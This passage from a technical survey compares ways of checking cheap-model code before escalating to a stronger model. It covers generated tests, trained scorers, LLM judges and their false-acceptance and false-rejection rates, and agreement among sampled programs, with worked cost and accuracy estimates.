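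Missing rules raise the false acceptance rate, while wrong rules mainly cause false rejections. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid input, the tests caught only six of the 30 wrong programs, although the remaining expected outputs were all correct. When they instead added a wrong rule alongside the correct ones, the tests still caught all 30, but about 17% of the expected outputs were wrong.

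Mutation testing, which plants bugs to see whether a suite catches them, can overrate tests with wrong expected outputs, because these reject correct and faulty programs alike. In one comparison, tests written with only the reminder caught 96% of the planted bugs and tests based on the rules caught 94%, but some of the first group's success came from such errors. In a task to format durations, those tests expected "1h 0m 0s" where the correct answer was "1h".

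Generated tests need to be tried on programs known to be correct, just as tests written by people do. Yin and colleagues recommend using several valid solutions that differ in ways the task allows, though they have not measured how much this helps. A new request comes with no known correct program, and the strong model may be the only source of one. The operator can still try generated tests on past tasks with accepted solutions, to find out which tester and prompt produce reliable tests before relying on them.

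## Ranking several candidate programs

When a call to the strong model costs a hundred times as much as a call to the cheap one, the cheap model can write dozens of programs for the same money, and one of them may be correct. A ranker only has to put that program first, but a cascade also has to detect when none of the candidates is correct, because it should escalate those tasks.

### A perfect order with no threshold

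Suppose a cheap model writes two programs for each of three tasks, and a ranker scores them:

| Task | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 (correct) | 0.8 (wrong) |
| B | 0.5 (correct) | 0.3 (wrong) |
| C | 0.7 (wrong) | 0.6 (wrong) |

The ranker makes no mistakes here, since it puts the correct program first on A and B, and C has no correct program. But a threshold of 0.5 accepts the wrong program for C, and a threshold of 0.8 rejects the correct program for B. Any threshold between 0.5 and 0.7 makes both errors.

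Adding 0.3 to both scores for B and subtracting 0.3 from both scores for C would make 0.75 a perfect threshold. The ranker would still return the same three programs, so a ranking test could not detect the improvement. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much this matters for general chat responses. The study kept the top-scoring 30% of all responses to 378 prompts, much as a cascade accepts its most confident answers. Six scoring models fell short of the best possible selection by 0.40 to 0.53 points on a five-level helpfulness scale. At most 0.055 points of that shortfall came from misordering responses to the same prompt, and the rest came from comparing responses to different prompts.

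The overall level of a model's scores for a prompt still carried some information. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's average score, the selected responses became worse for all six models. They also trained some models to match each prompt's average rating and others only on differences within a prompt. The models trained only on differences ordered responses slightly better but selected worse ones overall. A ranker's raw score may therefore help a cascade decide when to escalate, but its ranking accuracy does not show how much. None of these responses were selected for code correctness.

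Accepting programs by a score threshold requires scores that are close to the true probabilities of correctness. A ranker can order programs perfectly even if its scores are far from those probabilities. *Easier to Judge than to Find*, a 2026 paper on choosing examples for prompts, calls the threshold test feasibility testing, as opposed to ranking. If every score is within 0.05 of the true probability, a program accepted at a threshold of 0.90 is at least 85% likely to be correct. If the system accepts none, each candidate is less than 95% likely to be correct.

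Another approach is to estimate directly whether every candidate is wrong. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) does this for arithmetic-related tasks by giving "none of these" its own probability and rejecting all the candidates if that probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.25, the system rejects every candidate when "none of these" has a probability of 0.3, even if the best candidate has 0.4.

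A judge that scores well across tasks may still rank the answers to a single task poorly. In an example from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the best of four answers has a quality of 0.90, but the judge gives all four the top score. The system then has to choose at random, and the expected quality of its choice is 0.74.

### How a trained scorer is built

The usual trained ranker for code is an outcome reward model, which scores a finished program without running it. Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, built theirs as follows:

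1. A 7B model wrote 128 programs for each training problem, and the researchers labelled each program by running the problem's tests.
2. They formed up to six pairs per problem, each with one correct and one wrong program.
3. They took a small language model, with 500 million or 1.5 billion parameters, and added a scoring head, a final layer that outputs one number instead of text.
4. They trained it to give the correct program in each pair the higher score.
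5. In use, the model scores every candidate for a new problem, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. This is best-of-n selection.

The training loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(score of the correct program − score of the wrong program)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry objective. It compares only programs for the same problem, so it gives the scorer no direct reason to put different problems on a common scale. Orlanski and colleagues describe the score as the probability that a program passes all the tests, but the objective does not ensure this.

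The pairs also leave out the tasks that matter most for escalation. A problem with no correct program cannot provide a pair, and only 36% of the contest problems in the training data had one. The scorer was therefore never trained on problems where every program was wrong.

Many patch scorers instead take the task and the attempted solution as input and predict "YES" or "NO". The score is P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)). Each attempt has its own label, so the training data can include tasks on which every attempt failed, and the score can naturally be interpreted as a probability.

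*CodeScaler* (2026) reports that a trained code scorer ranked a correct program above a wrong one 87.9% of the time, and that the top-ranked program in a group was correct 79.8% of the time. Correct programs scored 10.94 on average and wrong ones 3.77. The paper calls the scores well calibrated, but they are not probabilities, and these figures measure how well the scores rank and separate correct and wrong programs.

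We can estimate how such a scorer would perform as a check if we assume the scores of correct and wrong programs follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that accepted 90% of correct programs would also accept about a third of wrong ones. With this threshold, the cascade in the earlier 1,000-task example would solve about 730 tasks, compared with 770 for the strong model alone. A threshold that accepted only 5% of wrong programs would accept about 53% of correct ones. The cascade would then solve about 776 tasks but call the strong model about 660 times.

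### Coverage and selection

Coverage is the share of tasks for which at least one candidate is correct. *Large Language Monkeys* showed in 2024 that coverage keeps rising over a very large number of attempts. Gemma-2B, a small model, raised its coverage of contest problems from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

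Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while a single attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. These figures assume an oracle, because the hidden tests picked out the correct patches. The oracle was itself unreliable for 11.3% of the issues, whose tests could give different results for the same patch. With 250 attempts, a wrong or fragile patch has more chances to pass by luck.

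*Large Language Monkeys* used mathematics problems to study selection without such tests. Llama-3-8B's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, choosing an answer by majority vote or with a reward model improved accuracy at most from 40.5% to 41.4%. Majority voting levels off because a rare correct answer does not change which answer is most common. A reward model could in principle find the rare answer, but this one did not.

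Hassid, Remez and colleagues (2024), in *The Larger the Better?*, compared running a large code model once with running a small one many times on the same computing budget, which is closer to the choice in a cascade. One run of the 70B Code Llama model used about as much computation as ten runs of the 7B model, and about as much time as 14. When the benchmark's tests were used to select the program, the small models beat the larger ones by 5–15% on HumanEval and MBPP at small budgets. On the harder APPS problems, the 13B model did well, but the 7B model fell behind at larger budgets, probably because it wrote too few correct programs.

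When no tests were available, Hassid and colleagues ranked the 7B model's programs by the probability a language model assigned to their text. Larger ranking models chose better programs, and even the 7B model improved on its own single best guess by ranking its samples. However, all of these rankings did worse than a single answer that a larger model produced with the same budget by choosing the most probable next token at each step. Adding LEVER, a trained verifier, did not help. Hassid and colleagues expected this because LEVER relies heavily on the results of running the code.

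Both studies used models that are now old, and later rankers are better. In *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) trained small models to judge whether code is correct. As rankers, these judges outperformed RankEF, an earlier trained ranker that also used execution results, and were competitive with models 5 to 25 times larger. More importantly for a cascade, Crupi and colleagues also measured how often the judges misclassified correct and wrong programs, which RankEF's developers had not done.

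Better rankers have not closed the gap between coverage and selection. Galanti and colleagues found this gap with model-written tests, and it also appears in the work on repository patches discussed below.

### Trained scorers against full test suites

A trained scorer is less accurate than a good test suite, but it may be much faster. Orlanski and colleagues measured both properties on contest problems from CodeContests, on HumanEval and MBPP, and on school mathematics solved by writing programs. Their accuracy measure was the chance of choosing a correct program from 64 candidates. These are the results on the three coding benchmarks with programs from a 7B model:

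| How the system chose a program | CodeContests | HumanEval | MBPP | CodeContests programs checked per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common program | 2.6% | 84.2% | 66.4% | 64,778 |
| 1.5B scorer | 6.3% | 81.4% | 69.7% | 23 |
| Ten tests, then most common program | 17.1% | 92.5% | 86.1% | 121 |
| Ten tests, then 1.5B scorer | 18.1% | 90.1% | 86.6% | 66 |
| Full test suite | 20.7% | 96.0% | 90.0% | 3 |

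The full suite also defined which programs were correct, so its accuracy is the best that any method could achieve with these candidates.

Orlanski and colleagues report that the scorers were on average 33% more accurate than choosing the most common program. Nearly all of that average gain comes from CodeContests, where the baseline accuracy was only 2.6%. On HumanEval, the scorers did worse than choosing the most common program.

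Running ten tests before the scorer helped far more. On average across benchmarks and scorers, a test filter followed by a scorer was 11.6 times as fast as the full suite and 8.3% less accurate in relative terms. Checking 100,000 contest programs this way cost between $1.30 and $2.40, compared with $28 for the full suite. Removing programs with syntax errors or style warnings first was not worthwhile because it eliminated less than 3% of the candidates.

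Most of the accuracy came from the tests. On CodeContests, adding the scorer after ten tests raised accuracy by only one percentage point and nearly halved the speed. On HumanEval, it lowered accuracy. The scorer helped more on contest programs from a 14B model, raising accuracy from 25.8% to 28.1%. An operator who can run even a few tests should run them first, then check whether the scorer helps. A scorer makes more sense when running any test takes a lot of time or computation, for example because each program needs its own software environment.

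The tests helped the scorer by removing wrong programs that it had ranked too high. Programs with syntax errors were already near the bottom, at an average position of 97 out of 128. Those that failed tests averaged 65. Many contained a small mistake in otherwise plausible code, such as `/` where the program needed `//`, Python's division that rounds down to a whole number. Another was `int(x / y)` in place of `x // y`. For −3 divided by 2, the first gives −1 and the second gives −2. The two look almost the same to a model that only reads the code, but one test with a negative number can tell them apart. (Some of the other patterns that Orlanski and colleagues list are not bugs. They include overflow in large whole numbers, which cannot happen in ordinary Python.)

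The experiment did not test when to escalate. The system had to return a program even when every candidate was wrong, which was the case for most CodeContests problems. However, a cascade could send a problem to the strong model when the test filter removes every candidate. Across the benchmarks, ten tests removed all 128 candidates on 12.6% of problems. This rule would miss many failures, since the final choice was wrong on 82% of CodeContests problems, 10% of HumanEval problems and 13% of MBPP problems.

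*From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return* (2026) defines a complete rule of this kind for sets of four programs. The system returns the first program that meets the check's requirements, or nothing if none does. For one model, gpt-oss, adding a structural requirement reduced the number of correct programs returned from 25 to 24, because the requirement rejected a working program. A cascade would have escalated that task.

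### Why a few tests remove most wrong programs

On CodeContests, the ten tests removed 90% to 97% of candidates. The choice of tests also made little difference. When Orlanski and colleagues drew tests at random, their measure of error varied by only three to five percentage points between draws. They conclude that wrong programs from language models tend to fail broadly, so almost any test will catch them.

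The paper reports false positive rates of 60% and 51% for two small models with ten tests, but it does not define the term. The measure can hardly be the false acceptance rate used here, because ten tests eliminated at least 90% of candidates. The figures support the claim that the choice of tests mattered little, but an operator should not put them into the cascade formula.

This result differs from the earlier audits, in which wrong programs failed only on decimals, empty lists or mixed upper and lower case, because those audits covered only programs that had already passed some tests. Suppose a weak model writes 1,000 programs, of which 20 are correct, and ten tests catch 95% of the 980 wrong ones. The 49 wrong programs that remain still outnumber the 20 correct ones. Most wrong programs fail badly and the tests remove them, so those that remain mainly have subtle faults.

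How well tests filter out wrong programs also depends on the strength of the model that wrote them. Orlanski and colleagues used models with at most 14 billion parameters on hard contest problems, where most attempts were far from correct. In the data of Yu and colleagues, a far larger share of wrong patches passed the tests when a strong model had written them. A handful of random tests is therefore a good way to discard a weak model's failures with little compute, but it becomes less effective as that model improves. The programs that pass need tests aimed at subtler errors before they can be accepted.

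### Scoring patches to real projects

Running tests takes more resources for a patch to a large project, since each attempt needs a working copy of the project and its dependencies, so a scorer that only reads the attempt is more appealing. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained such a scorer on recorded attempts by AI agents, which search through a project, edit files and run commands. They labelled each attempt by running the project's tests, and the scorer learned to estimate the attempt's chance of success. Using it to choose among several attempts raised the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved from 20.6% to 32.0%. That gain measures how well the scorer ranked attempts, but doesn't show whether it gave low scores on issues where every attempt had failed.

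Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, compared such a scorer with generated tests. A trained agent explored the project and wrote tests for each issue, and the system also ran the project's existing tests. With 26 attempts per issue, the results were:

| Method | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 34.4% |
| Choice by tests alone, or by the scorer alone | 42–43% |
| Choice by both together | 51.0% |
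| At least one correct attempt (coverage) | 64.4% |

Tests and the scorer worked well together because they had different weaknesses. The tests often gave the same result for correct and wrong patches, so they could not distinguish the two. The scorer made finer distinctions, but the agent's written reasoning could influence its scores more than the patch itself could. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) also warns that scorers which don't run code can respond to style.

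R2E-Gym's rule for using existing tests shows how a ranker differs from a check. The rule keeps the patches that pass the most existing tests and gives the others a score of zero. If every patch breaks at least one test, the patch that breaks the fewest is still kept and may be selected. A cascade would need an absolute requirement instead, such as passing every test that passed before the change.

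Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, came closest to testing whether a patch scorer can be used to decide if a patch should be accepted. They compared two scorers that were almost equally good at choosing among attempts, improving the result by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. But the scorers' AUROC, the chance that a correct attempt scores higher than a wrong one, differed by 0.095, and one was three times better calibrated. On eight randomly selected issues, the better scorer separated successful from failed attempts well enough, in their view, for "a reliable threshold for acceptance". The other often gave successful attempts low scores and failed attempts high ones.

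They then built a larger scorer, SWE-RM, and compared it with the SWE-Gym scorer and one from DeepSWE, a project that had improved on R2E-Gym's scorer. Each scorer chose among 32 attempts per issue by Qwen3-Coder-Max, which solved 67.0% of issues with one attempt. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between the scores and the share of attempts that succeeded, so lower is better.

| Scorer | AUROC | Calibration error | Issues solved after selection |
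|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 0.752 | 0.283 | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE | 0.740 | 0.139 | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | 0.768 | 0.047 | 74.6% |

The two older scorers did worse than taking one attempt. A year earlier, SWE-Gym's scorer had raised results by 11 points with a weaker agent, so a scorer, like any other check, needs retesting when the cheap model changes. The length of the attempts may be part of the reason. Most earlier scorers were limited to 32,000 tokens, and when Shum and colleagues set that limit on their own scorer, only 12.5% of the attempts fit.

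The AUROC figures compare attempts across all 500 issues, so they are better evidence than the selection results of how well a shared threshold would work. Even SWE-RM's 0.768 is low for this purpose. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a threshold that accepted 90% of correct patches would also accept about 60% of wrong ones, and a stricter threshold that accepted 5% of wrong patches would accept only about 27% of correct ones. With the stricter threshold and one attempt per issue, the system would accept about 20% of the patches, and about 92% of those would be correct. This would save money only if the attempt and the check together cost less than a fifth of a call to the strong model. In Kiyani and colleagues' terms, SWE-RM is therefore well calibrated but not very sharp.

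Choosing the best of many attempts makes the threshold harder to set, because the highest of 32 scores is likely to be an overestimate. The chance of a false acceptance also grows with the number of attempts, as it does with the length of a cascade. If each wrong patch independently has a 5% chance of passing, there is an 81% chance that at least one of 32 wrong patches will pass. An operator who plans to accept the top-scoring program should therefore set the threshold using the top scores from past tasks with the same number of candidates.

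Shum and colleagues used their scores to select attempts and to train a coding model, but not to decide when to call a stronger model. Their training results show that the scores' absolute values matter. The model improved smoothly when trained with the better of their two early scorers, but training with the other eventually collapsed, even though both ranked attempts equally well.

Shum and colleagues found that calibration also depended on the proportion of successful attempts in the scorer's training data. With two successes for every failure, the calibration error on Qwen3-Coder-Max was 0.121, and selection solved 71.0% of issues. With one success for every eight failures, the calibration error rose to 0.541, though selection still solved 70.6%. A scorer trained mostly on failures probably learns to give low scores, which would cause needless escalation with a model that usually succeeds.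 If the scores still rank programs well, an operator may be able to correct this without retraining by recording how often past programs at each score were correct.

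## Asking a language model to judge, and comparing independent answers

Tests need expected outputs, and a trained scorer needs many labelled programs. A cascade can avoid both by asking a language model whether a program is correct, or by having the cheap model solve the task several times and comparing how the programs behave.

### Judging by reading

A single-call judge receives the request and the program in one prompt and answers yes or no, sometimes with an explanation. It normally cannot run the program, so it must infer from the text what the code would do.

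Gu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, tested this on "counterfeits", wrong programs that look plausible enough to pass a weak check. One task was to report whether any two strings in a list have the same length. A counterfeit solution looped over `zip(s, s)`, which pairs each string with itself, so it returned `True` for every non-empty list. The correct output for the prompt's second example is `False`, so running that example would have exposed the fault.

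On sets that were half correct programs and half counterfeits, CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to accept programs, so they did much better on the correct ones than on the counterfeits. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the time, without this bias. When Gu and colleagues asked the weaker models to predict a counterfeit's output, they often gave the output of a correct program instead.

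The models were no worse at judging their own counterfeits than at judging other models', so switching to a different judge of similar strength would not have helped. Judging was also no easier on problems the model could usually solve, so an operator could not have assumed that the judge was reliable even on easy tasks.

In *CodeJudge-Eval*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024) asked 12 models to judge 1,860 programs written for contest and interview problems. In the easiest version, the models had to say whether a program was correct, failed to compile or had some other error. GPT-4o scored 84%, but always answering "some other error" would have scored 81%. Two small open models scored about 10%, roughly what a judge would get by calling every program correct, which suggests they were strongly biased towards accepting programs. The overall scores do not show whether the better models were biased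 towards accepting or rejecting programs.

### Current judges and their two error rates

By 2026, the more common complaint was that judges rejected too much correct code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched pairs of correct and faulty Python functions to judge. On average, the models rejected 42% of the correct functions when they gave only a verdict, and 61% when they also had to explain a rejection and fix the code. They accepted 12% of the faulty functions in the first case and 8% in the second. In nearly half of the explanations for rejecting correct code, the models claimed a flaw in the logic, often without giving an input that would show it. In another 14%, they relied on a requirement that was not in the task.

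Some of those rejections were right. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study and found that the code meant to confirm the MBPP labels never ran the tests, so some programs labelled correct were wrong. Farrag removed the programs with doubtful labels, added Java versions of the HumanEval tasks and used six newer, inexpensive models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The models rejected 10.6% of the correct programs when asked for only a verdict and 16.0% when also asked for an explanation and fix. They accepted only about 1% of the faulty programs.

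The newer models were also better judges. Even with the original labels and scoring, Farrag found that they rejected correct programs about a third as often as the older models had. But they differed widely. On the cleaned set, when the models gave only a verdict, GPT-6 Luna rejected 24.8% of correct programs and GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 1.9%. Farrag also describes RTLReview-Bench, a 2026 test of 12 current models on hardware designs. Those models rejected between 2% and 59% of correct designs, and all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones.

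Farrag then checked the "correct" programs that the judges had rejected and found 79 with real faults that the first round of cleaning had missed. Excluding them lowered the judges' false rejection rates to 3.7% and 5.9%. Farrag left these programs out of the false acceptance figures, but they are the most useful evidence in the study for a cascade because they contain mistakes that had gone unnoticed in reference solutions and their translations, such as an integer too large for its type. The other faults in the study had been planted.

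We can estimate from the reported rates that the judges accepted these 79 programs nearly 60% of the time when asked only for a verdict, and about 40% of the time when they also had to explain and fix. The true acceptance rates for such faults are probably higher, because Farrag searched mainly among programs that at least one judge had rejected under the longer prompt. This selection also favours the longer prompt in the comparison. Still, some of the longer prompt's extra rejections were of programs that were wrong, so the false rejection rate alone is not enough reason to choose the shorter prompt.

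The judge in *DevBench* (2026), a code completion benchmark, also tended to accept plausible code. In 19 of 31 misjudged completions, it overrated code with a subtle error, such as an off-by-one boundary or the wrong variable. In the other 12, it rewarded unrequested extra code. The judge was scoring relevance and helpfulness, which may partly explain this tendency.

Other judge benchmarks do not measure the two errors separately. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes CodeJudgeBench, which compares 26 judges on pairs of good and bad answers. Like other ranking tests, the benchmark does not show how well a judge would decide which answers to accept.

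Showing the judge some test results helped only slightly. When Farrag ran the examples from the task description and added the results to the prompt, false rejections fell by 1.5 percentage points and false acceptances by 0.5. If a program fails a reliable example, the cascade can reject it without calling a judge.

### Judges that explore the repository

A patch often depends on code in other files. An exploring judge can open those files, search for definitions and follow function calls before it answers. In an example from *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026), a Django patch called `format(self.data.year, "04d")`. The call looks like it uses Python's built-in function, but the file defined its own `format`, which expected a date, so the patch raised an error.

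An exploring judge with an ordinary prompt missed this. Ugare and Chandra then gave it a template that required it to state what each patch changed, trace every relevant test through the code and support its conclusion with evidence. With the template, it looked up `format` and found the error.

The main experiment used 200 patches written by an AI agent, half of them correct. The judge had to decide whether each patch would give the same test results as the developers' fix.

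| How the judge worked | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One call with the issue and both patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| One call, plus the full text of the changed files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Exploring the repository | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Exploring the repository with the template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

For Opus, exploring the repository without the template gave no improvement. The judge took about 38 steps per patch with the template and 20 without it.

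A judge in a cascade could not be expected to reach 93% on new tasks, because this one saw the developers' fix and could read the tests. A cascade that had the correct fix could just return it. The method is more useful for training, where the answers are known but running every project's tests takes a lot of computing.

The 93% also combines both kinds of error. Ugare and Chandra report them separately for 170 harder pairs of patches. With the ordinary prompt, Opus was right on 78% of equivalent pairs and 79% of non-equivalent ones. The template raised these figures to 93% and 83%, which left Opus more likely to accept a non-equivalent pair than to reject an equivalent one. In about half of its remaining mistakes, it missed a difference that made one patch fail.

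*Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (Rajan, 2025) divides code checking among four agents, which cover correctness, security, performance and style. The agents apply fixed rules and are not language models. In Rajan's own evaluation, they caught 54 of 71 faulty programs (76%) but also flagged 14 of 28 correct ones (50%). The system's overall accuracy was 69%, while rejecting every program would have scored 72%. It flagged many of the correct programs because they lacked error handling that its rules required. It gave a clear pass to only 2% of 300 patches by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

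A model can also be strict when judging its own code. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExeCRE*, asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to judge programs it had written for contest problems. When it accepted a program, it was right 94% of the time, but it rejected 55% of the correct programs. Some of the correct programs it rejected may have been slow, because the prompts had asked for simple brute-force solutions and the study counted slow programs as correct.

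The table applies these error rates to the earlier 1,000-task example, in which the strong model alone solves 770 tasks. The error rates come from different kinds of program, so the table shows the effect of each pair but can't be used to rank the judges.

| Check | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted | Lean | Tasks solved | Calls to the strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen, verdict only | 42% | 12% | Rejection | 764 | 605 |
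| Farrag, verdict only, planted faults | 3.7% | 1% | Slight rejection | 797 | 418 |
| Farrag, with explanation and fix, unnoticed faults | 5.9% | About 40% | Acceptance | 718 | 275 |
| Ugare and Chandra, template, hard pairs | 7% | 17% | Acceptance | 764 | 374 |
| Rajan, rule-based specialists | 50% | 24% | Rejection | 737 | 604 |
| Dong and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% | 4% | Rejection | 775 | 716 |

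The two rows from Farrag's study show that the cascade's accuracy depends heavily on how hard the cheap model's mistakes are to detect. Its wrong programs will include both obvious failures and subtle ones. With the longer prompt, the cascade would be less accurate than the strong model if more than about a third of the wrong programs were as hard to detect as the unnoticed faults.

### Running several programs on the same inputs

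Comparing programs by their outputs avoids the difficulty of judging code by reading it. The cheap model writes several programs for one task, and the system runs them all on the same inputs and groups those that give the same outputs. This method needs test inputs but not the correct outputs.

Suppose a cheap model writes ten versions of `get_positive`, and the system runs them on `[0.5, 0, 3]`:

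| Filter and output in the program | Result | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| `item`, kept if `item > 0` | `[0.5, 3]` | 6 |
| `item`, kept if `item >= 0` | `[0.5, 0, 3]` | 3 |
| `int(item)`, kept if `item > 0` | `[0, 3]` | 1 |

At most one group can be correct. A cascade could return a program from the largest group if that group is large enough, and escalate otherwise. Here a single decimal input is enough to separate the `int` program from the correct ones, even though the `int` program passed all of HumanEval's original tests.

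Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned disagreement into a measure with a guarantee. Incoherence, I, is the probability that two independently generated programs give different outputs on a randomly chosen input. The error, E, is the probability that one generated program gives a wrong output on such an input. They prove that

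I ≤ 2E

If two programs disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The chance of that is at most the sum of their individual chances of being wrong, which is 2E. The error is therefore at least half the incoherence. In the example, two programs drawn at random disagree 54% of the time on this input, so the error on it must be at least 27%, and it is in fact 40%.

Valentin and colleagues say that the method never produces false positives, meaning it never reports an error on a task where the model always gives the right output. This guarantee concerns all the programs the model writes for a task, not the one program a cascade would return. In the example, the method correctly reports an error, but the program from the largest group is correct. A cascade that escalated after any disagreement would reject that program. The guarantee also requires each input to have only one right output, so it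 fails on a task such as "return any word of maximum length".

The guarantee also puts no upper limit on the error when incoherence is low. Showing that incoherence is low takes many samples. To be 95% sure that it is at most 1%, a system would need about 300 comparisons without a disagreement, each between two newly generated programs. Valentin and colleagues therefore reused a small set of programs, normally ten per task, on 1,000 generated inputs.

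They tested 16 models on HumanEval and MBPP. The programs disagreed on 66% of the HumanEval tasks where a model made some error, and on 69% of those in MBPP. When all the programs agreed, the average error was still 5% on HumanEval and 19% on MBPP. This error is the share of outputs that were wrong. Since a faulty program may be wrong on only some inputs, the share of accepted programs with a fault would be at least as high.

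More programs caught more errors, but the gains shrank. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Programs per task | Cost for all MBPP tasks | Errors detected, MBPP | Errors detected, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.76 | 40% | 33% |
| 5 | $4.40 | 64% | 58% |
| 10 | $8.81 | 72% | 70% |
| 25 | $22.03 | 77% | 83% |
| 50 | $43.95 | 81% | 82% |

Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more varied, also helped. On MBPP, detection rose from 54% at a temperature of 0.2 to 81% at 1.0. Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 raised detection only from 68% to 74%.

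### Giving some programs more weight

A majority vote can be wrong even when no single mistake is common. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with a coupon that is valid if the subtotal is at least 25 and the number of items is at least 3. Three programs are correct, two wrongly require a subtotal above 25, and two wrongly require more than 3 items. For 3 items with a subtotal of 25, both mistakes produce "invalid", so the wrong answer wins by four votes to three.

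Their method, ExeCRE, marks whether each program's output matches the majority on each of many inputs. It then applies the Dawid–Skene model, a statistical method for combining the answers of unreliable annotators. The model first estimates which side is right on each input, then uses that to estimate each program's error rates, which it uses to revise the first estimate. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle. In the coupon example, ExeCRE gives the three correct programs much higher scores than the other four, although a simple agreement score barely separates the two groups.

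ExeCRE chooses a slow but simple reference program rather than the final answer. The program's outputs then serve as expected results for testing a faster solution. If no program scores at least 0.95, ExeCRE adds no tests. A cascade could use the reference program in the same way, or escalate when no program reaches the threshold.

With DeepSeek-V3.2 on 182 contest problems, ExeCRE accepted 69% of the correct programs, and 87% of the programs it accepted were correct. These figures imply a false acceptance rate of about 20%. At these rates, the cascade in the 1,000-task example would solve 751 tasks with 509 calls to the strong model. With DeepSeek's own judgement, it would solve 775 tasks but need 716 calls. Agreement would therefore save more money but accept more wrong code.

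The share of accepted programs that were correct was 88% for GPT-5.2, 69% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 50% for Llama 3.1 8B. An operator who uses a very weak first model to save money therefore cannot rely on agreement between its programs to filter out the incorrect ones.

### When every program makes the same mistake

As with CodeT, comparing programs does not expose an error if the model misreads the task in the same way every time. If ten programs for Haeri and Ghelichi's `clamp` task all lacked the unstated error check, they would agree on every input, including those where all ten are wrong. Incoherence would be zero, and would stay there however many more such programs the model wrote.

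The Dawid–Skene model has a similar weakness, because it assumes that programs make their mistakes independently. Dong and colleagues checked whether shared mistakes misled ExeCRE. When all the wrong programs for a problem behaved alike, ExeCRE chose a wrong one 10% of the time, about as often as when they behaved in many different ways. But every problem had at least one correct program, and the problems whose wrong programs all behaved alike had only two wrong programs on average. The check therefore did not cover cases where all or nearly all of the programs share a misreading.

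Programs generated from reworded requests may share fewer mistakes. Rajan describes Meta Prompt Testing, a method by Wang and Zhu that generates programs from several paraphrases of a request and compares their outputs. On HumanEval, it caught 75% of wrong programs and flagged 8.6% of correct ones. Paraphrasing cannot add a requirement that the original request left out. Using different models may also help, though they often make the same errors. Programs with the same security hole can also agree on every ordinary input. Rajan makes this point about code vulnerable to SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands through a text field.

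### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and a cascade can use these probabilities as a confidence score at no extra cost if the provider returns them. The probability of a whole program is the product of its token probabilities. This product shrinks as the program gets longer, so systems usually average the token probabilities instead. Averaging can hide a low probability on a token that determines whether the program is correct. If a model gives `>=` a probability of 0.3 and 19 other tokens 0.99 each, the geometric average is still 0.93.

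A high probability means that the text is typical of what the model would write, not that it is correct. Gu and colleagues' counterfeits were all likely enough that a model produced them at a moderate temperature. The score can still help decide what to escalate, as Bouchard found on LiveCodeBench.

The other option is to ask for a confidence figure directly, or to read off the probability a judge assigns to "correct". Dong and colleagues' comparison included a small model trained to judge code, and its probabilities were far from calibrated. They had to set the threshold at 0.06 for it to accept about half of the programs. Their results imply that about 45% of the programs below that threshold were correct, compared with at most 6% if the probabilities had been calibrated. Part of the gap may come from counting slow programs as correct.

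If 45% of past programs scoring below 0.06 were correct, the cascade can use 0.45 as q in the escalation rule for programs in that range. This correction does not change the order of the programs, so it cannot fix a score that ranks wrong programs as high as correct ones.

### What each signal costs

A call to GPT-6.2 Astra costs about 2.1 cents for the earlier request, which has 600 input tokens and 400 output tokens. If Astra instead judges Luna's program, it reads about 1,000 tokens, which costs 0.8 cents. With 320 tokens of reasoning, the judgement costs as much as having Astra write the program, and a rejection adds the cost of having Astra write it anyway. A strong judge makes more sense for long programs, since reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, but only if its verdict is short.

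Luna would judge the program for less than 0.04 cents, even with 500 tokens of reasoning. Its high false rejection rate in Farrag's study matters more than its price, because each needless escalation costs about 2 cents. GLM 5.3 Flash would probably cause far fewer needless escalations, so an operator should compare several cheap judges on past programs before choosing one.

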